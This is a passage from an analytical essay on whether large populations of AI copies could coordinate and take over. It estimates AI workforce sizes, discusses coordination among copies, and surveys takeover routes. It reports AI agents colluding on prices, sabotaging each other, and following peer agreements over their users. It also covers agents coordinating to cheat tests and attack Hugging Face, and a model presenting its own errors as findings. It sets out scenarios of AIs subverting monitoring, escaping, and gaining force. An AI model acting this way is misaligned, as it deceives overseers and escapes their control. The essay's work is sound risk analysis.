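Counting hours worked makes the comparison more favourable to the AIs. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. On that basis, 300 million copies do the work of about 1.3 billion employees.

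The calculation generalises easily. Let C be the computing budget in FLOP, r the FLOP/s needed to run one copy at human speed, s the copy's speed as a multiple of human speed, and T the running time in seconds. The number of copies is then

N = C ÷ (r × s × T).

Karnofsky's case sets s to 1 and T to one year. Making each copy ten times as fast cuts the number of copies to about 30 million, but each does ten years of thinking in the year, so the total work is unchanged. This assumes that running a copy ten times as fast takes only ten times the compute, which is optimistic.

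If r, the compute needed to run one copy, is 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^14, the same budget provides only about 30 million years of work. The copies would still outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one, but they would equal only 0.6% of the world's working-age population, and the argument would depend much more on how fast they could multiply. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the likely size of the first AI population, likewise says that if human-level AI is expensive to run, the world just after its invention looks almost the same as before. By its account, a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be more like doubling the US workforce.

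The formula counts the total computation available but leaves out how quickly the developer can use it. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once for as long as the developer kept the chips on. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is cautious in this respect.

### Where the inputs came from

Karnofsky took his framework from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level AI would need, then estimated when a developer could afford to train one. Karnofsky picked values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumed that running the AI would take about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that developers would have about ten times as much computing for training as her central estimate had available in that year.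 That amount of training is at about the 30th percentile of Cotra's estimate of what would be required if the AI can learn from tasks with quick feedback.

Both choices seem to inflate the result. Replacing them with the central figures for 2036 gives 10^29 divided by 10^15, or only about 3 million years. But on Cotra's central view, 10^29 FLOP would not be enough to train a human-level AI, so these two figures should not be combined. Developers would have to wait for larger training runs, and by then they would also have more computers to run copies on. This is why Karnofsky could say that the central assumptions would give a bigger population than his own assumptions did.

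The number falls if someone discovers a way to train with less compute. If training takes 10^28 FLOP and running the model takes the same compute as before, the sum again comes to about 3 million years. Such progress is hard to predict. According to a later discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had taken the speed of algorithmic progress from the only study of it that existed at the time. Karnofsky used the calculation to set bounds, and did not expect human-level AI to arrive as a single model from one enormous training run.

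### Earnings, hardware and cheaper copies

The number of copies could grow from the initial three hundred million. Copies that do skilled work can earn money, which their owners can use to rent more computers. The AIs could also rent them themselves, since cloud companies do not usually require customers to appear in person. Copies can also research ways to run each copy on less computing power. Karnofsky thought the two processes together could lead to explosive growth, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

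Suppose, with invented figures, that the amount of hardware doubles every year and the computing power needed to run each copy halves. The number of copies then quadruples each year, from 300 million to 1.2 billion after one year and 4.8 billion after two, which is about the number of working-age people in the world.

A version of this loop already exists, although people make the decisions in it. Customers pay for work that models do, and AI companies spend that money, along with much of their investors' money, on computing. According to *Our latest work*, a listing from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Newer chips also run models more efficiently. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew far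 more than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

Chip supply limits the hardware half of the loop. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Growth in new sales has slowed since a surge in 2023. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that new sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An AI population that earned a fortune in this market could outbid other users for chips, but the world's total would grow only as fast as factories could make them. Factories don't limit research that cuts running costs, because a better program can go onto existing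 chips at once. Software is therefore likely to produce the fastest growth, at least in the first months.

### Steinhardt's faster, smaller workforce

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reached a much lower number by starting from language models instead of brains. His *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023) forecasts the abilities of a hypothetical model called GPT2030. He was concerned with faster research and misuse, and did not argue that such a model would take over.

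Steinhardt began with GPT-3, a model from 2020. The computation used to train it could instead have generated about 900 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. He took the speed of human thought to be 380 words a minute, which made this output equal to roughly 3,400 years of work. For GPT2030 he forecast 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

Karnofsky's figure is about 170 times as large. Steinhardt noticed a similar gap between his estimate and Cotra's, and guessed that it came mainly from the limited supply of human writing. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model parameter for each token of data, while running the model takes about two for each token it produces. The compute used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. If developers run short of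 text and cannot find a good substitute, the AI workforce that can run on each model's training compute stops growing.

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to work at five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. He estimated that the training hardware could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed, which is equivalent to 300,000 copies at five times human speed. Under his rule for increasing speed, a developer can replace k³ copies with one copy that is k² times as fast. With k equal to 5, every 125 copies become one copy running 25 times as fast. The 300,000 copies would then become 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed, with a fifth of the total output.

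He also wrote that 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. The computing budget is large enough for this work, but if training took 1.2 years, which he said was possible, the developer would need about six times as many chips as it had used for training to finish in that time.

Anthropic already sells speed in this way. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that customers can run its Claude Fable 5.2 model 2.5 times faster at double the price per token. An hour of a fast copy therefore costs five times as much, so a fixed budget pays for a fifth as many copies, rather than the quarter or so expected from Steinhardt's rule.

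A workforce of 1.8 million would be somewhat smaller than the US armed forces, but it could still produce far more than a small profession does. Steinhardt estimated that the United States has about 3,000 mathematicians, and calculated that GPT2030 could produce at least ten times their annual output every few days. It might also outproduce experts in computer security or weapons design, and a takeover would depend far more on fields like those than on the average field of work.

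### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assumed that AIs would be both numerous and exceptionally able. He described AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected clusters large enough for this by about 2027.

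To convey the danger, Amodei asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world, able to take ten mental actions for every one of ours. This is equivalent to 500 million people thinking at normal speed, not far from Karnofsky's 300 million. He concluded that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He did not think a takeover was inevitable, and he thought people's chances were good if they acted carefully.

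His conclusion is easier to accept than Karnofsky's because he assumed greater ability. He imagined 50 million people who all surpass the best living scientists, whereas Karnofsky wanted to show that ordinary human ability was enough. An argument about people that capable does not establish much about the threat from 50 million competent office workers.

### How many AI workers the chips could support

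The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to public estimates, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. If running a copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, that much compute is enough for about 160,000 years of work.

Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI, 10^14 operations per second, has held up better. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 2026 benchmark in which one Nvidia GB300 chip supported 57.5 AI agents at once, while one older H200 chip supported 1.4. The GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or about 4 × 10^13 per agent. The same calculation for the H200 gives about 7 × 10^14. Karnofsky's estimate lies between the two, though neither figure is for a human-level AI.

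The gap between the two chips shows a weakness in the formula. At that precision, the newer chip does only two and a half times as much arithmetic but runs about forty times as many agents. A chip running a language model spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and large models also need fast connections between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore included memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also used memory bandwidth to count AI research agents.

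*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many advanced chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component. Multiplying by the number of agents each chip could run gave tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, enough to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion workers. Delays in building data centres could push these dates back.

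Other forecasts are similar in scale. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类* reports that the chip analyst Dylan Patel put OpenAI's AI workforce at 10 million in 2026 and expected it to reach a billion within three years.

| Source | Number of copies | Speed | Assumed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | About 300 million for a year | Human speed | A skilled remote worker |
| Steinhardt | Enough for 1.8 million years of work | 5 times human speed | Uneven, superhuman in some fields |
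| Amodei | Millions, or 50 million in the thought experiment | 10 to 100 times human speed | Above a Nobel Prize winner |
| Li and Bye | Tens to hundreds of millions, or 1.9 billion with a cheaper model | Counted in hours only | That of 2026 models |

Chips made by the end of 2027 could support an AI population about the size of Karnofsky's, years before 2036, the date he assumed. But he counted copies of one model running on one developer's hardware, and these chips belong to many companies and run many different models. A single misaligned model would have only a share of them unless it could take over the rest or get other models to cooperate with it.

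Customers can already buy DeepSeek V4 Pro at service levels that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measures at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. By Steinhardt's measure of human thought, these are about 2, 7 and 21 times human speed, roughly the upper part of the range he forecast for 2030. A model that generates text quickly may still be slow to finish tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, compared with about 75 minutes for the model it replaced. The new model succeeded 72.6% of the time.

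### Whether the agents are human-level

Li and Bye count any model session that runs without stopping as an "agent." Karnofsky's argument holds only if each copy can do a skilled person's job, and Epoch AI has tested whether models can do this, using its own staff's work.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

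Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that topped Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding.

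A hundred million agents that score 65% are not equivalent to 65 million workers. Hong and colleagues pointed out that the models may be earning marks for the easier parts of each task, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of the results. Someone still has to find the mistakes. But when a model reaches the required standard, a company can hand over the whole task at once. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

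Results on freelance work show a similar gap and rapid progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test made up of paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges found Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects. When the test was first released, the best score was 2.5%.

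Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition left out dealing with other people, which Karnofsky's AIs would have to do well. Models are already far better than most people in some fields, and Mowshowitz noted that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A system could therefore become dangerous in a narrow field such as hacking while still failing at Epoch's office work. But Karnofsky's argument is about a population of AIs that can do nearly everything, and judging by the November results, it does not yet apply to the agents companies are running.

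If models reach human-level ability after the chips are in place, growth in their numbers may provide little warning, because a human-level workforce would not have to start small. A software update could turn tens of millions of flawed agents into capable ones within days.

### Why a million copies may not equal a million people

Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a million copies checking a plan may all overlook the same flaw, which people with varied experience might catch. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the estimates of a million copies is no more accurate than averaging those of ten independent people. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that copies would be poor at catching one another's mistakes.

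The similarity of copies' errors matters most for judgements, such as whether an attack would succeed. It matters less when copies divide up a job, for example by searching different programs for security holes, or when a computer can check the answer. Being alike also helps copies share what they learn. Steinhardt calculated that a million copies doing this, each learning at human speed, could gain about 2,500 years of experience in a day. A developer can also make copies' errors less alike by training groups of them for different specialities.

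Experiments are a harder limit. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the project to just over six months. More generally, if thinking takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s), which cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). Steinhardt listed the cost of experiments among the main obstacles to using GPT2030, and Amodei acknowledged that the physical world might slow down the AI "geniuses" he describes.

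Yudkowsky had answered this objection by supposing that a fast-thinking AI would soon build nanotechnology, which would let it act quickly in the physical world too. Without nanotechnology, physical work would still delay it. Large numbers would help a little, since many copies could plan many experiments to run in parallel, and better theory could make some experiments unnecessary. Still, an AI population would probably gain most at first in mathematics, software, hacking and finance, where results come back in seconds, and would be slower to develop new weapons or factories. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but take up chips that could otherwise run more copies.

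It is also hard to find useful work for a huge number of new staff and to coordinate them. Walmart, the largest private employer, took decades to reach about two million workers. Steinhardt guessed that GPT2030 would need correction after only a few days' worth of human work, which at five times human speed means every several hours. If 300,000 copies each needed ten minutes of a person's attention every five hours, 10,000 supervisors would have to be on duty at all times.

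AI managers could direct the copies, and a truly human-level AI would manage about as well as people do. But skilled people with email have never built a working organisation anywhere near the size of 300 million, so human-level management would not be enough to show that 300 million copies could organise themselves in a year. A takeover might not need all of them, though. A few hundred thousand well-directed copies would still be many times the size of most of the security teams and research institutes they were up against.

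Demand for AI labour may also fall short. Li and Bye estimated that if only a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would have to bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Revenue growing at its recent rate would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers do not want that much AI work, the earnings meant to pay for more hardware will not appear, and Karnofsky's growth loop will slow.

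Karnofsky considered a world in which people deliberately run few human-level AIs and leave most of their computers for other uses. He borrowed Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single AI that escaped and obtained some money could cheaply rent those computers and fill them with copies of itself.

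## Whether many AI systems would act together

An AI that could release self-replicating nanomachines would need no allies, because one hidden release would be enough to defeat humanity. The 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's argument have no such weapon and depend on their numbers, which help only if enough of them work towards the same end. If a third of the world's AI capacity turned against humanity and the rest stayed loyal, the loyal systems would have twice the capacity of the rebels, even without human help.

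There are three ways in which many systems might turn on people, or fail them, at about the same time.

AI systems might cooperate deliberately, by exchanging messages and agreeing on a plan. To do this, they need a way to communicate, some reason to trust one another, and a division of the gains that each prefers to staying loyal.

AI systems might behave alike without communicating. Two copies of a model that face the same situation may make the same choice, much as two identical thermostats switch on at the same temperature. This requires a common trigger but no trust between the copies, and blocking their communication would not prevent it.

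Failures might also add up even if the AI systems have nothing in common. For example, a bank's AI might misread a market in the same week that a power company's AI cuts off the wrong customers, and each failure would make the other harder to repair. But, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the result is more likely to be a collapse than a takeover.

A takeover that needs many AI systems to act together is far more likely if their choices are correlated. Suppose, with invented figures, that at least 30 of 100 systems must turn against humans in the same week, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least 30 turn is less than one in a trillion if they choose independently, but 5% if all 100 always make the same choice.

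### Ngo and Dai on mutual policing

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether influence-seeking systems would want the correlated automation failure that Christiano described. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen the safeguards. Ngo compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and promises that would still bind them afterwards.

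For example, suppose a system's current position is worth 10 units to it, a successful revolt would bring it 15, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. On average, it gains by revolting only if the chance of success is above two thirds. If its position were worth 3, any chance above one in five would be enough. The systems best able to revolt have more to lose, so they need a higher chance of success before revolting is worthwhile.

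Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI risk, replied that not acting might be worth less than it seems. Influence-seeking systems might expect people to organise and take back influence from them. They might also expect to seize human property during a catastrophe, or to receive more power from people desperate for help. If the system in the example expects to lose half its position by not acting, a one-in-three chance of success is enough to justify acting.

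Dai also doubted that a revolt needs much coordination. In China's warlord era, which began in 1916, the central government lost control of its armies and many commanders began ruling their own territory. Dai called this a correlated "military commander failure". The government lost the country even though the commanders had no common plan and often fought one another. The example is good evidence that control can collapse without a conspiracy, but weaker evidence for a lasting takeover, because the warlords' divisions helped a rival government defeat or absorb many of them by 1928.

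Dai thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they cannot see how a coup would let them serve their values better than their existing power does. Whether AI systems would be as content with the power they had depends on their goals.

Ngo answered that the key issue was whether a group of systems able to cause a catastrophe and gain from it could coordinate despite opposition from other systems. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He did not explain the difference, but much of it is probably that fewer systems would have to agree. Three country-sized powers need only three two-way agreements, while 300 companies would need 44,850 for every pair to have one. Any company in the group could also report the others to the police, whereas countries have their own armies and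 no police above them.

Dai asked whether systems would eventually reach that size if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo thought they probably would but was unsure. It would depend on whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, how willing the others are to gamble, and what rules they set up among themselves.

Dai then pointed out that peace might be little better for people, because systems that expect to control nearly everything eventually have no reason to "rock the boat", and people would still lose control of the future. Ngo said he was mostly questioning whether things would turn out badly in this particular way. His argument is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, since AI systems that police one another are protecting an order that suits them, and people benefit only as long as that order includes them.

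### The balance of power

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that the spread of AI to many companies and governments would not protect people if AIs collectively had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. He thought the expectation that AI systems would hold each other in check was a reasonable objection to many other horror stories about AI and military technology. He discussed how AIs might coordinate only in a footnote, where he suggested that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

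The reply is valid, but its premise assumes most of what the objection disputes. Two AIs whose goals differ from ours may have goals that differ just as much from each other's. An AI devoted to one company's output and an AI devoted to a competitor's might both want to get rid of regulators, yet have no plan for afterwards that suits them both. They could communicate by email, but neither could tell from the messages whether the other would keep a bargain, or whether a security team had sent them as a trap.

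Karnofsky's comparison with civil wars and revolutions is more persuasive. He used it to answer people who expect clear warning signs. A discontented population mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government. When it sees a chance to band together and win, it can go from peace to fighting very quickly. AIs might likewise wait for such a chance, with only scattered incidents in the meantime.

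Revolutions often fail to start because people don't know how many others will join, and governments increase this uncertainty by using informers. Copies of one AI model may face less of it, since each can predict what the others will do from what it would do in their place.

Cooperation might also succeed in some countries and fail in others, which could produce Shulman's patchwork, mentioned earlier. He imagined several centres of power, each made up of people and AI, none much stronger than the rest. Some lose control to their AI systems before the others solve alignment. In his example, AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. Both kinds of state then survive indefinitely.

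A patchwork of AI-controlled and human-controlled states requires far less agreement among AIs than a global revolt does. The systems inside one government may all run on one or two models, and they need no allies abroad. The takeover is only partial, though, and it stays partial only if the human-controlled states can defend themselves.

### What copies of a model share

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, so they have much the same knowledge and habits. In a comment on Christiano's post, Dai argued that AIs could avoid the coordination costs that hold back human organisations by merging their goals or becoming clones of each other. Dai also suggested that countries that allowed AI-managed companies to merge would gain an advantage over those that did not, and might end up with one AI running the whole economy.

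Copies of an AI system with identical weights can still have different interests. They have little to fight over if they all want the same state of the world, but two copies can be opposed if each wants its own assignment to succeed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage each other's work, lock each other out and make hostile programs look like a rival's.

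The outcome depended on the model. Across 120 four-hour runs per model, those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended with one copy winning by force or with no settlement. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out. In several runs, its copies agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages, and the losers then followed that agreement instead of their users' instructions. In many of the peaceful runs across the models, however, the copies cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

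Copies of an AI system also make the same choices when nobody has set them against each other. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a project. In a market game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny without one by watching the public listings.

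Acting alike can also defeat the agents' own purposes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a cleaner test. Nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources, and a group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to one resource and at least two to the other. When all nine agents, running the model Sol, saw the same number in their instructions, none of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs, and 17 sent every request to a single resource. When each agent saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups finished all eight.

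This kind of similarity makes it more plausible that many copies would fail at the same time, but it does not give them a plan, which would usually require them to do different things.

### Teams that do worse than a single agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a well-behaved model stays well behaved in a team. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated this for five Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

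Teams tended to sacrifice the patients' interests. With Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

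Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was much weaker for the news task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent with the authority to fix anything unsafe.

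In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software.

In the computing scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could talk to each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

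Both studies are evidence that separate failures can add up even when each model behaves acceptably alone, but they are weak evidence about whether agents would join forces against people. An agent that ignores a fault because it lies in someone else's part of the program is not conspiring with anyone, and an agent that cancels a rival's job is competing for its own user. A team in which nine agents in ten do nothing would also be poor at carrying out a rebellion.

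That weakness may not last, because simple changes removed much of it. In the clinic scenario, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, Paliskara and colleagues raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% by giving teams clearer instructions. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%. In the computing scenarios, teams of four and eight agents beat the coordinator when they were given a leader told to put the most valuable work first.

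### Cooperation that nobody had arranged

In July 2026, some AI agents became leaders of other agents. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

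The agents cooperated deliberately. One handed its research to another that had more computing time left, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They invented rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing risky steps, although one agent gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing messages cryptographically. Signatures solve part of the trust problem that Karnofsky's email suggestion leaves open, because agents can verify who sent a message, but they still can't be sure the sender will keep a promise.

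The agents did little of the policing that Ngo hoped for. Of 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* records one that refused to take part. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson noted that there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. He added that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group was not a fair sample. These agents also had little to lose, unlike the powerful systems Ngo had in mind.

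The incident was also far from a revolt. The agents were trying to pass a test. They had nearly the same problem, and a cheat that worked for one would help the rest, so they had no gains to divide. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of it to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The case does show that agents can find each other, organise and break rules together without anyone telling them to, which Karnofsky had to assume in 2022.

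According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrating agent. Such training is likely to spread. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models directly for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts to form teams.

Other training pushes agents towards conflict. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending-machine market after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and to run businesses. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

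## Gaining force through money, people, software and existing weapons

Even AI systems that cooperate perfectly run on computers that people own and can switch off. Without nanotechnology, they have to move from sending messages to controlling physical force by slower methods, most of which people could interrupt.

### A headquarters that others hesitate to attack

In an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that if everyone realised AIs were trying to defeat humanity, governments could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

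In his main case, people deploy AI as widely as is profitable. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies, and AI systems help make business decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military aircraft. The AI systems could then get a headquarters in several ways. They could give human allies valuable inventions or trading strategies and have those allies buy land and rent servers. The site would officially belong to people, so the authorities would have little reason to look at it. They could also threaten a political leader or a chief executive, or use a company's own server farm while appearing to work for the company. If they already operated enough weapons, they could defend a piece of territory or offer some government a deal.

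An AI headquarters would earn money and expand, and it would not have to stay secret. Karnofsky compared it to the small countries that larger ones leave alone because attacking them would not be worth it. Outsiders might know that the AIs at the headquarters wanted autonomy and had behaved badly, yet still disagree about whether this justified a war. When these AIs attacked, AIs elsewhere would help them. People could shut down the helpers they caught, but each time they would lose a server or robot they needed for their own defence.

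Karnofsky's other case is the "dry tinder" world, in which people run few human-level AIs and one of them escapes. It would start with a few copies on hacked servers and some human helpers, and might look like a small trading firm. He thought this world was in many ways more dangerous, since the escaped AI would have little competition for server space. But the AI would also start with far fewer resources, because nobody would have put AI in charge of companies, robots or weapons.

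Steinhardt's 2023 estimates suggest that start would be hard. He assumed that a network of hijacked computers might deliver 10^18 operations per second, enough in principle to run about 2,500 copies of a human-level model at human speed. But the engineers he consulted thought that spreading a large model across ordinary home computers would make it about a thousand times less efficient, which would leave two or three copies. An escaped AI would do far better in a data centre, but the operator would charge for the machines and monitor them. So the slow case depends heavily on money and on people willing to sign contracts.

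### Scenarios from Steinhardt, Shulman and *AI 2027*

For each of four short scenarios, Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that "something like it" was possible. The scenarios involve a version of GPT2030, the model in his forecast, that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion and plans about as well as a person.

In one scenario, a user tells the model to collect every fact about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Gathering information becomes its overriding aim. It breaks into computers to run thousands of copies of itself, realises that people will try to stop it, and disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems before they can. In another scenario, companies compete by making their business AI more and more ruthless. One system develops cheap household robots with a hidden capacity to kill, and customers buy hundreds of millions of them. The robots outnumber the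 American and Chinese armed forces by more than ten to one, and the AI uses them to eliminate its competitors.

The remaining two stories begin with people who mean harm. In one, a government launches an AI-driven cyberattack, and some copies of the AI lose the restrictions that kept them on target and spread until nobody can use a digital device. In the other, terrorists use a stolen model to help engineer a virus. Both would be catastrophes, but no AI seeks control in the virus story, and the runaway copies' only goal is to multiply.

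On closer study, Steinhardt found hacking and biological weapons harder than he had expected, and he somewhat lowered his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Two biologists told him that the terrorist scenario was probably infeasible as written. He considered the scenarios involving business robots and a runaway cyberattack the most plausible. He wrote that humanity would not obviously lose even in the information-gathering scenario.

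Shulman gave a longer account in 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* how misaligned AIs could take over. Shulman said the decisive moment comes early, before any robots use force. Developers use software to train AIs, monitor them and restrict what they can do. If AIs can subvert the computers that run this software, people lose control without knowing it. They keep receiving good reports from what Shulman called a "Potemkin village".

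If the AIs are patient, people build the means of takeover for them. Rival powers automate their industries and armies because each fears being helpless against the other. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back from automating, but one whose rivals are close behind may take the risk. Eventually a largely automated military disobeys an order.

AIs might act sooner if they feared discovery or expected newer models to replace them. They would then have few machines of their own, so Shulman expected them to rely on methods that require more knowledge than equipment. They could steal money and hire people without revealing who was paying them. They could threaten a pandemic, which might make governments hesitate to bomb the server farms, much as nuclear weapons deter an invasion. They could also offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in exchange for land,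 workers and protection. Shulman's historical model was the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local peoples who hated Aztec rule supplied most of the soldiers and later came under Spanish rule.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The model then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to the older model rather than to the company.

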